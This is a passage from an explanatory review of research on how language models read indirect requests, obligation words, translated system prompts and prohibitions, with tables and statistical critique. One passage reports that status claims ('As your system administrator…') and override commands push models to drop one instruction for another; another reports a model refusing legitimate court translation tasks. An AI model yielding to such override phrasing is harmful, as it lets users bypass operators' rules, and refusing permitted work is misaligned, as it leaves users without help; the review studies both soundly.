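Much of this seems to come from models reading the directives literally. Five of the models scored below 25% on the indirect directives, which is worse than guessing, so they must have favoured a wrong answer. Seven models also beat the human participants on the items where the literal reading was correct. Mistral Medium, for instance, scored 87.5% on those items and 45.8% on the indirect directives, while people scored 75.2% and 80.1%. A model that always chose the literal reading would score 100% and 0%, and most of the models leaned that way. Claude 3 Opus didn't, and its scores of 69.2% and 74.7% were balanced much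 like the human ones.

Some of the answers that Koo and colleagues counted as correct are debatable. In one item, a member of staff tells people queuing outside a restaurant "It's sold out". The answer key treats this as a suggestion to eat elsewhere, but all 52 participants and all twelve models said that the speaker was giving information, so the key is probably wrong.

This study has no English version, so it can't show whether Korean is harder for models than English. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested both languages. Its benchmark, READI, has 57 Korean and 45 English items, each with a picture of the situation, an utterance and four possible intentions. The utterances come from three steps on the directness scale: conventional requests ("Can you open the window?"), strong hints ("I wish we had some fresh air") and mild hints ("The air feels stuffy").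 The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the eight models, including HyperCLOVA, a Korean commercial model.

| Model | Language | Conventional request | Strong hint | Mild hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | English | 93 | 100 | 87 |
| Gemini 3 | Korean | 100 | 89 | 83 |
| GPT-5.2 | English | 93 | 100 | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | Korean | 100 | 82 | 67 |
| HyperCLOVA | English | 87 | 93 | 53 |
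| HyperCLOVA | Korean | 100 | 81 | 76 |
| Qwen3 8B | English | 93 | 93 | 40 |
| Qwen3 8B | Korean | 100 | 48 | 44 |

Conventional requests were easy in both languages for all but the two weakest models. Strong hints were harder in Korean, and mild hints were hard in both languages, though GPT-5.2 and HyperCLOVA did better on the Korean ones. Each English score is based on only 15 items, so one answer changes it by almost seven percentage points. Kim and colleagues also had native speakers write the Korean items for Korean settings instead of translating the English ones. They trace some of the errors to food culture and to words that imitate sounds or movements, so the lower Korean scores may reflect the subject matter of the items.

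There is no human baseline either, which matters for items like the Korean restaurant queue. Without one, we can't tell whether GPT-5.2's 53% on English mild hints is a serious failure or whether people would disagree about those items too. When the researchers shuffled the pictures so they no longer matched the utterances, GPT-5.2 still got 73% of the English items and 65% of the Korean ones right, so the words and answer options were often enough to identify the right answer.

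Kim and colleagues report that models which missed the context usually took the utterance for a plain statement. But models also found hidden requests in simple remarks, and Kim and colleagues don't report how many errors there were of each kind. Literal reading is therefore only a plausible explanation of the errors here, though it is well supported for those in the earlier Korean study.

Italian seems to follow a similar pattern. In *Direct and Indirect Interpretations of Speech Acts*, Orsini and Brunato found that models handled conventional indirect requests fairly well, while success with less conventional ones depended more on model size. In all three languages, models seem to start having difficulty when the grammar no longer marks the request and the hearer has to infer it from the situation.

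### When there is no keyword

Turkish marks obligation with a suffix and Japanese with a conditional phrase, so a model can't identify it in either language by a single word like "must". A search found no tests of how models read such forms in Turkish, Japanese, Hindi or similar languages, although it could easily have missed papers written in those languages. Even Park and colleagues in Korea and Abe and colleagues in Japan used English sentences.

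If models depended on keywords to recognise obligation, Turkish should cause them trouble. English "must" looks the same in every sentence, while the Turkish suffix is *-meli-* in *gitmeliyim* ("I must go") and *-malı-* in *kullanmalısın* ("you must use"). A model might then recognise the obligation in common verbs, whose forms it has seen thousands of times, but miss it in rare ones. This would be simple to test. A strong model would probably recognise it in rare verbs too, because predicting the next word of a Turkish text requires keeping track of suffixes, and this one is very regular.

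Japanese carries a different risk because *tabenakereba naranai* ("must eat") literally means "not eating won't do", with two negatives and no word for obligation. A model that overlooked one of the negatives, as Gemma did with the car, could reverse the rule's meaning. This mistake seems unlikely with such a common phrase, which models have probably learned as a whole, but more plausible with casual forms such as *tabenakya*, which leave out the second negative.

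Hindi's three obligation constructions combine an infinitive with *hai* ("is"), *caahiye* ("should") or a verb that means "fall". *Hai* and the verb for "fall" are everyday words that usually have nothing to do with duty, so a model has to recognise their combination with an infinitive. A model that relied on individual words might still detect *caahiye* but miss the "fall" construction, which is the most forceful of the three.

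The toner experiment would adapt well to these languages. A Turkish version could say that certified suppliers *kullanılmalı* ("should be used" or "must be used"), that they *kullanılmak zorunda* ("have to be used") or that their use *önerilir* ("is recommended"). A model would have misread the suffix *-malı* if it treated it like a recommendation in a regulation where Turkish readers rated it as binding. Japanese might give a clearer result, because *-nakereba naranai*, *beki* and *hoo ga ii* run from strong to weak. The small fine should stay in the prompt, because without it most of the English-language models followed "must" and "should" equally well.

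## Do commands in a system prompt work the same way after translation?

The toner experiment tested one rule at a time, but a working product's system prompt can contain dozens of instructions, and a business with customers in several countries may translate them all. In *Imperative Interference*, Tony Mason of the University of British Columbia argues that translation can change how such instructions affect one another. He says commands that support each other in English interfere with each other in Spanish because imperatives carry a different social weight in the two languages. Mason's experiments found differences between languages but provide only weak evidence for that explanation.

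### One prompt in four languages

Mason tested the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The prompt contains many emphatic commands, such as "NEVER use TodoWrite" (TodoWrite is the assistant's to-do list tool). In earlier work, Mason had divided the prompt into 56 blocks. Every version kept the 34 blocks whose removal would have broken the tools or the security rules, while the other 22 could be removed. Gemini Flash 2.0 translated all 56 blocks into Mandarin, French and Spanish, with instructions to keep the commanding tone and leave tool names in English.

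For each removable block, Mason wrote a probe, a user message that shows whether a model follows the block. Simple programs scored some answers, for example by looking for forbidden emoji, and the model under test judged the rest of its answers itself. Mason reports 7 self-judged probes in one place and 18 in another. If 18 is right, most scores depend on how strictly each model judges itself. The user messages were always in English. Mason ran each probe three times at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next token, so the three answers were probably nearly identical.

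The table shows the average score for the full prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | English | Mandarin | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.853 | 0.783 | 0.774 | 0.736 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.781 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.755 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.799 | 0.786 | 0.771 | 0.757 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.726 | 0.819 | 0.753 | 0.788 |

Three of the models did best in English. Mistral did worst in English and best in Mandarin, although its developer is French.

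These gaps come from only 22 probes, so a single probe going from complete success to complete failure moves the average by about 0.045. Haiku's gap of 0.117 between English and Spanish is equivalent to fewer than three such changes. One block tells the model to hand complex analysis to an agent called "Explore". The Spanish translation changed the name to the ordinary verb *explorar*, despite the instruction to leave tool names alone, and Haiku's score on that probe fell from 1.00 to 0.22. That one word accounts for about 30% of Haiku's gap. In another block, the Mandarin translation put "prefer" in bold, and Haiku's score rose from 0.50 to 1.00. No native speaker checked the translations.

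Some scores changed in opposite directions for different models after translation. One block restricts what the assistant may do during a commit, the step in which a programmer saves a set of changes. On its probe, Haiku scored 1.00 in English and 0.00 in Mandarin, while Gemini's scores were the reverse. But Mason reports that in a later experiment Gemini scored 0.00 in every language, even with the original wording. Either one of the reports is mistaken or Gemini's Mandarin score went from 1.00 to 0.00 on the same test.

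### Removing one instruction at a time

To find out how the instructions affect one another, Mason used ablation, which means removing a part of something to see what changes. The steps are:

1. Run all 22 probes with the full prompt and take the average score. This is the baseline.
2. Remove one block, run the probes again and take the new average.
3. Subtract the baseline from the new average.
4. Put the block back and repeat with the next one.

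Mason calls a block cooperative if the result is negative, meaning the model followed its instructions less well without the block, and competitive if the result is positive. For example, removing the ban on time estimates lowered Haiku's English average by 0.140. The block's own probe can account for at most 0.045 of that drop, so the removal must also have lowered the scores for other instructions.

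Mason ran this experiment only on Haiku. The table shows the effect of removing five of the blocks.

| Block removed | English | Spanish | French | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time estimates | −0.140 | +0.078 | −0.021 | −0.094 |
| No new files | −0.099 | +0.066 | +0.002 | +0.064 |
| No overengineering | −0.098 | +0.033 | −0.020 | +0.074 |
| Repeated TodoWrite reminder | −0.090 | +0.057 | −0.045 | +0.009 |
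| Objectivity | −0.054 | +0.102 | −0.032 | +0.015 |

In English, removing any of the instructions hurt performance. In Spanish, most removals improved it, so the same instructions seemed to interfere with each other rather than work together. The effects were mostly weak in French and mixed in Mandarin.

Adding the effects to the baselines casts doubt on this pattern. Without the ban on time estimates, Haiku would score 0.713 in English and 0.814 in Spanish. Spanish also leads when any of the other four blocks is removed, so of these six versions of the prompt, English leads only in the complete one. A more likely explanation seems to be that the English baseline came out too high and the Spanish one too low. Since every effect in a language uses the same baseline, an error in it would push all 22 effects in the same direction.

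Temperature zero doesn't prevent this kind of error, because a small, irrelevant change to a prompt can change the answer. The Mandarin prompt had 43% as many characters as the English one, so in another experiment Mason padded it with neutral filler to test whether length explained the results. Overall, the padding slightly reduced the differences between models, and Mason rejected length as the explanation. But it changed one of Gemini's probe scores from 0.0 to 1.0 and one of Haiku's from 1.0 to 0.28. Removing a passage might also have a large effect, whatever the passage says, so the removal experiment needed a control in which Mason removed something irrelevant.

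Mason also reports a correlation of −0.274 between the English and Spanish effects, and treats it as confirmation that the pattern inverts. With 22 blocks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.62 to +0.17, so the true correlation could easily be zero. No two languages had a positive correlation. That could mean that translation thoroughly rearranges the relationships between instructions, but random error would produce the same result.

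Mason then removed blocks in pairs. Instead of testing all 231 possible pairs separately, Mason used a set of prompt versions that each leave out some of the blocks, arranged so that every pair is missing together at least once. The average effect was −0.116 in English and +0.010 in Spanish. The instructions were cooperative in English, but "roughly neutral" is a fairer description of the Spanish result than Mason's "competitive", because the average is very close to zero and only 7 of the 22 probes had positive values. Mason acknowledges that no statistical test compared the two languages.

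### Rewording the instructions

Mason next tried to remove the differences by changing the wording, starting with the restrictions on commits. The new version replaced a chain of conditions and prohibitions with a labeled list, with entries such as "Disabled: TodoWrite, Task tools". The variance in each model's scores across the four languages, averaged over the models, fell by 81%, from 0.157 to 0.029. Haiku's Mandarin score rose from 0.00 to 1.00.

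Lower variance means the scores are more similar, but they may not be better. Gemini, for example, scored 0.00 in all four languages with every wording, so it was perfectly consistent by this measure.

The statistical evidence is also thin. Mason compared the reworded block with the 21 blocks that stayed the same. The reworded block would show the largest change by chance 1 time in 22, so a test based on this ranking can't give a p-value below about 0.045. The March 2026 text reports 0.029, which must come from a different comparison. It may compare the four models' variances before and after the rewording, because eight numbers can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, and 2/70 is 0.029. Whichever comparison was used, only one instruction was reworded. Its layout changed along with its grammar, and the new version spelled out the status of each tool. A second rewrite put the same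 rules in a compact bracketed list and reduced the variance by only 38%, so the format probably matters.

For the final experiment, Mason reworded three Spanish blocks and repeated the pairwise removals on Haiku.

| Original Spanish | Reworded Spanish |
|---|---|
| *Debes usar proactivamente…* ("You must proactively use…") | *Herramienta Task: Estado: disponible* ("Task tool: Status: available") |
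| *prefiere usar la herramienta Task* ("prefer to use the Task tool") | *Preferencia de herramienta: Task* ("Tool preference: Task") |
| *Utiliza estas herramientas MUY frecuentemente* ("Use these tools VERY often") | *Frecuencia de uso: muy alta* ("Frequency of use: very high") |

The average effect moved from +0.010 to −0.055, which Mason describes as a change from competitive to cooperative. Three blocks that Mason had not edited also went from positive to negative. Mason considers this the best evidence that commands burden the whole prompt, so removing a few makes the rest easier to follow.

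Nearly half of the change in the average comes from the first block in the table, whose value went from +0.274 to −0.380. The original wording of that block, *debes usar* ("you must use"), was already a statement with a modal verb, not an imperative. The new version also drops the obligation, since saying that a tool is available doesn't require anyone to use it. The largest effect in the experiment therefore can't show what happens when a command becomes a statement.

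Mason picked these three blocks because they had the strongest competitive effects, so an improvement was likely even if the rewording did nothing. If a teacher retests the three pupils with the worst marks, they will probably do better on average without extra lessons, because bad luck helped to put them at the bottom. This is called regression to the mean. Mason could have measured this effect by running the original Spanish prompt a second time.

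The spillover is harder to dismiss, but it was limited to a few blocks. Of the three untouched blocks that shifted, two concern to-do lists, like one of the reworded blocks, and their original values were only +0.012 and +0.011. The third, a rule about backwards-compatibility hacks, moved from +0.123 to −0.266, though it is unrelated to the reworded blocks. Two other untouched blocks barely moved, which suggests that the results aren't pure noise. However, the five probes that changed sign account for the whole change in the average, and the other 17 together hardly moved, whereas a lighter burden on the whole prompt should have had a broader effect.

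The experiment also lacks a condition that the comparison of languages needs:

| | Original wording | Three blocks reworded |
|---|---|---|
| English | −0.116 | Not tested |
| Spanish | +0.010 | −0.055 |

Without the missing figure, nobody can calculate the interaction effect. The same rewording might have moved the English average by a similar amount, in which case the effect would not be specific to Spanish. Mason also doesn't report whether Haiku followed the reworded Spanish prompt better overall, since a more negative average only means that removing blocks did more harm.

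### Instructions that contradict each other

Some of these instructions conflict in English too, because of what they require. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) had already found four direct contradictions in the English prompt. A general section tells the assistant to use TodoWrite all the time, while the instructions for commits and for submitting code forbid it, so an assistant making a commit has to break one of these rules. A translation might change which rule it follows, and a label such as "Disabled: TodoWrite" might resolve the conflict by making the exception clearer, but neither effect would depend on how Spanish speakers feel about commands.

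Contradictory instructions don't always measurably reduce compliance, though. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions in English, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The main instruction told the model to start every new or modified function with a particular comment. In some sessions, a second file told it not to put such comments inside functions. Neither this contradiction nor lengthening the instruction file from 25 lines to 500 had a detectable effect on compliance. The data were 10 to 20 times more probable if these changes had no effect than if they had one. The rule was very simple, however, and the result may not hold for more complex rules or in other languages.

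### Do imperatives carry more weight in Spanish?

Mason explains the results by treating instructions as social acts. In English, a series of imperatives supposedly sounds like one authority giving consistent orders. In languages where imperatives are "more personal and more direct", the same series supposedly sounds like several competing authorities, and the model has to resolve which one to follow. A label such as "Status: available" avoids the problem because it isn't an order.

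There is good evidence that models respond to social cues. In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of conflicting English instructions, such as to describe only the educational value of museum nights and to describe only their entertainment value. With nothing added, the models usually tried to do both. The researchers then put one of 400 short phrases before the second instruction. As a control, they put nonsense text in the same place, a kind of comparison that Mason's removals lacked.

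Compared with the nonsense, the meaningful phrases made all five models 43% to 233% more likely to follow only the second instruction. Claims of status ("As your system administrator…") and override commands ("Make this the sole focus right now") were among the most effective. So were appeals to reciprocity, such as "I've been patient and understanding with you", which claim no authority. The 13 types of phrase ranked similarly across models. But Geng and colleagues tested only English, and they changed the words around an instruction, not its grammar.

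The claim about Spanish is much less well supported. Mason cites no evidence that Spanish imperatives carry more weight than English ones, and no Spanish speakers rated the translated instructions. If anything, research on requests suggests the opposite. Chalupnik says Spanish speakers make direct requests more often than English speakers do, which would make a bare command less remarkable in Spanish. Mistral followed the Spanish prompt better than the English one. The French prompt, whose commands have much the same grammar as the Spanish ones, had weak effects on Haiku in both directions.

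The translation also adds a level of familiarity that the English doesn't specify. *Debes*, *prefiere* and *utiliza* are the familiar forms, used with someone the speaker calls *tú*. The formal equivalents are *debe*, *prefiera* and *utilice*. If social weight causes the interference, switching to the formal forms should change the results. This would be a much cleaner test than replacing sentences with labels.

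One of Mason's own comparisons weakens the case against imperatives. Mason divides the 22 removable blocks into 11 "procedural" and 11 "declarative" ones, and scores on the procedural blocks varied 2.9 times as much between languages. But the examples of declarative wording, "Do X" and "Don't do X", are grammatical imperatives, and the procedural example, "When X, do Y not Z", is an imperative with a condition attached. The comparison therefore suggests that results vary less between languages for simple commands than for conditional ones. It doesn't show whether they would vary even less for statements.

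Mason extends the explanation to training. In constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, a model learns from feedback based on written principles. Mason predicts that principles written as commands ("Be honest") could make a model's values depend on the language it is using. This prediction is untested. Testing it would require training two models on the same principles, written as commands for one and as statements for the other, and comparing their behaviour across languages.

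A search found no replication of any of the experiments. Replicating them would be cheap, because Mason published the code and data and the whole series cost $69. A replication would need newer models, independent judges and a rewritten English prompt.

### Which language should the system prompt be in?

Mason changed the language of the system prompt but kept the user's messages in English. The mismatch between the Spanish prompt and the English messages might alone explain some of the difference.

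In *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared using one English system prompt for everyone with translating it into each user's language. They combined ready-made sentences into 1,000 system prompts and tested three small open models on questions about academic subjects, mathematics and moral judgement in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. Accuracy was slightly lower with the English prompts than with the translated ones, and it varied more between languages. The researchers call the loss marginal and note that a single English prompt is easier to maintain.

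If translated instructions generally interfered with one another, the translated prompts should have done worse. However, Zhang and colleagues measured whether the models answered questions correctly, not whether they obeyed restrictions. They also found that prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning were associated with higher and more consistent accuracy across languages, while prompts assigning a role or a style were associated with lower accuracy. An automatic search for better prompts, limited to English, improved the study's four measures by 5–10%.

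Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) also found some benefit from matching the languages in their work on Swiss court documents, *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*. Llama 3.3 70B refused fewer legitimate translation and summary tasks when the system prompt was in the same language as the request. They tested one model on 500 requests and say a larger analysis is needed.

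### Commands, statements and conditions

*RCScore* (Jang, Ahn and Shin, 2025) compared some of these wordings in English, giving ten models the same instruction as a statement ("The problem should be solved step by step"), a question, an exclamation and a command. Accuracy differed by up to 16.7 percentage points between sentence types. That largest difference was five problems out of 30 in a mathematics competition, from a model that chose its words partly at random. When the same model always chose the most likely word, the difference shrank to two problems. These results give little reason to prefer one sentence type to another.

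The evidence about conditional instructions is better. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule, about marking functions with a comment, to the instruction files of 86 programming tasks. The direct version starts "Add the comment", another version adds a reason, and the conditional version starts "If you add or modify a Python function". The table gives the percentage of sessions in which the model marked every function it should have.

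| Model | Direct | With a reason | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 64.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6 | 49.4 | 35.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7 | 20.4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The conditional version did worst of the three with every model, although the differences for Qwen3-Coder-Next are too small to mean anything. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that a model has to detect that the condition applies before it can follow the rule, which adds a chance of failure. They used only one sentence for each version, so the particular wording may be partly responsible. The result fits Mason's comparison of simple and conditional commands, and both suggest that conditions are a bigger problem than imperatives. All three versions contain an imperative, and the researchers left out purely descriptive wording, which Mason recommends, because they didn't think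 it expressed an explicit policy.

The toner experiment shows that descriptive wording can work much less well when it leaves out the requirement. Okamoto and colleagues also tried a version in which the legal department's note mentioned a regulation covering purchases from uncertified suppliers but didn't say what it required. With no fine mentioned, the average share of compliant recommendations fell from 98% to 70%. Gemma 4 31B fell from 100% to 32%, while GPT-OSS-120B only fell to 96%. The researchers call the version that states the requirement "imperative", but "regulation now requires" is grammatically a statement too.

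### Writing instructions for several languages

"Declare facts, don't issue commands" is Mason's best-known practical recommendation and the least well supported. The evidence is four reworded blocks in one prompt, and the rewording changed much more than the grammar. Rewriting every command as a label could do harm if the label loses the obligation. "Refunds after 30 days: not allowed" is probably safe because it still contains the rule, but "Refund period: 30 days" doesn't specify how to handle a late request.

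Replacing conditional instructions with direct ones has moderate support. The evidence covers three models on one English rule, plus Mason's comparison across four languages. Many conditions are necessary, since a chatbot can't refuse late refund requests without checking the date. But "If you write a reply, sign it with the company's name" can become "Sign every reply with the company's name" without changing the meaning.

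Removing contradictions from a prompt is worthwhile, even though McMillan found no effect from one of them. If two rules conflict, the writer can't control which one the model will follow, and the choice may differ between languages.

Whether to translate the system prompt matters less than it might seem. The small models that Zhang and colleagues tested did slightly better with a translation, so a business that has good translations can reasonably use them. A business with only unchecked machine translations may do better to keep the prompt in English and specify the reply language. Safety needs a separate check in each case, because translating a system prompt may change how a model handles harmful requests.

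If the business does translate, someone fluent in the language should read the result and check that the names of tools and commands are unchanged, that "must" hasn't become "should", and that the forms of address suit the product. A fluent reader could catch mistakes like *explorar* in a minute.

The best-supported advice is to test each translated prompt on the model that will use it. Haiku got worse in Spanish and Mistral got better, so results for one model don't reliably predict results for another. The test should include realistic tasks, because McMillan found that compliance with the same instruction differed by 26 percentage points between two programming tasks. It should also include several harmless changes to the prompt, such as adding a neutral sentence. If those change the scores as much as the translation does, the translation probably isn't the problem.

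## Is a prohibition read as a prohibition in every language?

Several of the instructions that Mason translated were bans, including the ones on time estimates and new files. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of prompts that developers had written into software, found that 7% of the instructions told the model what not to do. A translator of such an instruction has to use the language's correct form for negative commands and make the negative apply to the right part of the instruction. If it applies to the wrong part, "you must not" can become "you don't have to".

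### Four ways to say "don't"

In the World Atlas of Language Structures chapter on prohibitives, van der Auwera, Lejeune and Goussev classified 496 languages by how speakers tell one person not to do something. They checked whether the verb has the same form as in a positive command, and whether the negative is the one speakers use in ordinary statements.

| Verb form | Negative | Languages | Example |
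|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in a positive command | Same as in statements | 113 (23%) | English: Don't go! |
| Same as in a positive command | Special | 182 (37%) | Mandarin: Bié dòng! ("Don't move!") |
| Different | Same as in statements | 55 (11%) | Spanish: ¡No cantes! ("Don't sing!") |
| Different | Special | 146 (29%) | Zulu: Musa ukushaya inja! ("Don't hit the dog!") |

The second and fourth rows add up to 328 languages, so about two thirds have a special negative for commands.

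English uses "not" in both commands and statements, though speakers have to add "do". Spanish also uses the same negative, *no*, in both, but in a negative command the verb changes from *canta* ("sing!") to *cantes*, a subjunctive, which is the form for things that are wished for or unreal. Mandarin verbs never change, but the negative does: statements use *bù* or *méi*, while commands use *bié* or *búyào* (literally "not want"). Zulu forms a prohibition by combining an infinitive with the special word *musa*, so a learner couldn't work it out from the command *Shaya inja!* ("Hit the dog!") or the negative statement *Awushayi inja* ("You do not hit the dog").

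These patterns follow language family and region. The first is typical of Germanic, Slavic and Turkic languages, the second of Southeast Asia and the third of Romance languages. Ochs (2021), in *Prohibitive and its relation with the imperative*, found that 28 of 37 languages in and around Daghestan, in the Caucasus, change both the verb and the negative, as Zulu does. The three Turkic languages among the 37 still form prohibitions as Turkish does, as in Kumyk *bar* ("go") and *barma* ("don't go"). An experimenter who picks one language of each type is therefore also picking different families, which differ in other ways too.

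### Why a special negative?

In *Prohibitives*, van der Auwera argues that an ordinary negative in a command could mislead the hearer. If most of the negatives people hear are in statements, they will at first expect a statement and have to start again when the sentence turns out to be a command. A special negative for commands prevents this. The two kinds of negative also differ in meaning. "John didn't run away" reports that nothing happened ("it is not the case that"), while "Don't run away" calls on someone to stop or hold back ("let it not be the case that").

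If false starts were the reason, special negatives should be more common in languages where the verb itself doesn't mark a command. They are somewhat more common in the article's sample, where 78 of the 106 languages without a dedicated imperative form (74%) have a special negative, compared with 236 of the 367 that have such a form (64%). Van der Auwera treats these proportions as roughly the same, and the difference is small enough to be chance. Word order is a bigger problem for the idea. In Dutch *Beweeg niet!* ("Don't move!") the verb comes first, so the hearer already knows it's a command when the negative arrives. Special negatives should be rarer in languages with that order, but according to the article they occur regardless of position, so the argument from meaning seems stronger.

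On this account, Spanish speakers who say *¡No cantes!* ("Don't sing!") soften the ban by expressing a wish that the hearer not sing. That may explain how the construction arose, but the construction goes back to the earliest Latin documents, so probably no one still hears it as gentle.

### "Must not" and "don't have to"

Speakers can also forbid things with words for obligation and permission, and then it matters what the negative applies to, which linguists call its scope. Logicians write □p for "p is obligatory", ◇p for "p is permitted" and ¬ for "not". If p is "you go", the negative can go in two places:

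- □¬p: it is obligatory that you don't go, so going is forbidden.
- ¬□p: it is not obligatory that you go, so you can go or stay.

| Language | Forbidden (□¬p) | Optional (¬□p) |
|---|---|---|
| English | You must not go. | You don't have to go. |
| German | Du darfst nicht gehen. | Du musst nicht gehen. |
| Japanese | Itte wa ikenai. | Ikanakute mo ii. |
| Turkish | Gitmemelisin. | Gitmek zorunda değilsin. |

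"You must go" and "You have to go" mean nearly the same thing, but their negatives do not. "You must not go" forbids going, while "You don't have to go" makes it optional, because the negative applies to going in the first and to the obligation in the second.

German is more regular. *Darf* means "may" and *muss* means "must", and *nicht* negates the modal in both *darf nicht* and *muss nicht*. "Not permitted to go" (¬◇p) is equivalent to "obliged not to go" (□¬p), so *darf nicht* is a ban, while *muss nicht* only removes an obligation. Translators can misread *muss nicht* because it looks like "must not". However, some northern Germans use *Das musst du nicht tun* to advise against doing something.

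The Japanese ban literally means "if you go, it won't do", and the optional version means "even if you don't go, it's good". Negating only the verb "go" in the ban gives *Ikanakute wa ikenai* ("if you don't go, it won't do"), which means "You must go".

In Turkish, the order of the suffixes shows what is negated. *Git-me-meli-sin* ("go-not-must-you") has the negative next to the verb, so it means "you must not go". To say that going is optional, speakers use a different construction, with *değil* ("not") after *zorunda* ("obliged"). Since *-meli* can also mean "should", *gitmemelisin* may be only advice, and notices often use *yasak* ("forbidden") instead.

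Other constructions are less predictable. French *il faut partir* means "it is necessary to leave", but *il ne faut pas partir* normally means "you mustn't leave", not "you needn't". Spanish *no hay que ir* can mean either "you mustn't go" or "there's no need to go". Swedish *får* can mean "may" or "have to", but it loses the "have to" meaning when negated, so *Du får inte gå* means "you mustn't go".

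### How a ban becomes an option

Suppose a hotel gives its chatbot the rule "You must not give out guests' room numbers" and needs it in German.

| | German | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Du darfst die Zimmernummern der Gäste nicht herausgeben. | You must not give out guests' room numbers. |
| Wrong | Du musst die Zimmernummern der Gäste nicht herausgeben. | You don't have to give out guests' room numbers. |

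"The chatbot must not give out room numbers" differs by one word from "The chatbot need not give out room numbers." If a caller asks which room a guest is in, a hotel chatbot with the second instruction may answer. The mistake could easily survive testing, because a chatbot that never gives out a room number satisfies both instructions. The hotel would find the problem only by having somebody ask for a room number. If □ means "it is required that" and p means "the chatbot gives out room numbers", then □¬p implies ¬□p, as long as nothing is both required and forbidden, but ¬□p doesn't imply □¬p.

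German speakers writing in English tend to write "must not" when they mean "need not". A manager who writes "Customers must not give a reason for a return" probably means that they don't have to give one. A chatbot that took this literally could turn away every customer who gave a reason.

A good translation system will probably handle sentences as short as these. The risk seems greater with ambiguous wording like *no hay que*, where the translator has to choose one meaning.

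### Naming the forbidden word

A model can also break a clear ban. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested this with 2,500 English prompts that each have one obvious answer, such as "The capital of France is ___". Rana asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in one word, first freely and then with an instruction not to use the obvious word. Rana collected 16 answers to each prompt with the ban, 40,000 in all.

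The main predictor of failure was how likely the model was to use the word without the ban. Rana calls this probability semantic pressure, written P₀. When it was below 0.2, the model broke the ban in 5% of answers, and when it was 0.8 or more, in 44%. The fitted curve is

probability of a violation = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 P₀))

which gives about 6% when P₀ is 0.1 and about 45% when it is 1. Individual prompts varied widely around the curve.

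Bans on a word are popularly thought to fail because naming the word makes the model more likely to use it. This may well happen sometimes, but most failures have another cause. Rana compared the word's probability with and without the ban. The ban failed for 624 prompts, meaning the model's most likely answer contained the forbidden word. The ban had raised the word's probability in 27% of these failures, compared with 13% of the successes. In another 40% of the failures it had lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough, and in the remaining third it had made little difference.

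Even the 27% is hard to interpret. A prompt counts as a failure only if the forbidden word becomes the model's top answer, so a word that began below 20% almost has to rise to qualify. Rana acknowledges that this definition creates part of the gap between failures and successes. The experiment also has no prompts that forbid the word without naming it or mention it without forbidding it. Rana suggests alternatives such as "Do not mention any cities", but these are untested.

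The task was also unusually hard because the model had to give a one-word answer to a question whose only good answer was forbidden. A chatbot that mustn't mention a competitor can still say many other things. Rana found errors in the first version of the paper and reran everything, so figures from that version are out of date.

Some related evidence comes from programming. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that models followed more than 99% of the constraints that suited their usual way of writing code, and that compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower for constraints that went against it. The paper infers that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y", because the second requires suppressing a habit. This is plausible and fits Rana's results, but the paper measured the difference between familiar and unfamiliar ways of coding.

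### Do models miss the "not"?

A model that breaks a ban may have ignored the negative or given it too little weight. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two failures using 648 pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same sentence without "not". They tested six open models released between 2023 and 2025 and compared the probabilities each model gave to two possible endings, so guessing would score 50%.

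The models chose the right ending for 92–97% of the positive sentences but only 45–58% of the negative ones. Yet in 95–98% of the pairs, adding the negative made the right ending more likely relative to the wrong one. For example, if "frog" is 20 times as likely as "dog" without "not" and three times as likely with it, the model has reacted to the negative but still answers "frog".

Zhou and colleagues traced much of the problem to the later layers of the network, where some components promote words that often occur together, regardless of the sentence's meaning. When they disabled those components, Llama 3.1's score on the negative sentences rose from 50.5% to 67.8%, which still left about a third of the answers wrong. The gain may be somewhat smaller on new sentences, because they tried every layer and reported the best result.

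Newer models make similar mistakes. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions that a model had answered correctly. They checked whether the answer changed, as it should when "What is the capital of Spain?" becomes "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer 48% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 60%, and the open model Gemma 3 27B 63%.

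These figures probably make the models look worse than they are in ordinary use. Almost nobody asks "What is not the capital of Spain?", and a person might reasonably take the "not" for a typing error and answer "Madrid". A ban in a system prompt is much less likely to look like a mistake. But Yoon and colleagues also found that models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it. Rana found the same pattern with forbidden words in a quite different test, where a negative was also least effective when the model had a strong expectation.

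### Disagreeing with "should not"

*Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) reports the most alarming figures about prohibitions. Elkins and Chun gave 23 models 14 moral dilemmas in English, each with a proposed decision, and asked whether the model agreed. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery for his daughter and has the chance to rob a store. The table shows how often the answers counted as endorsing the action, averaged over all the dilemmas, with the robbery as the example.

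| Proposal | Small open models | US commercial | Chinese commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| He should rob the store. | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| He should not rob the store. | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
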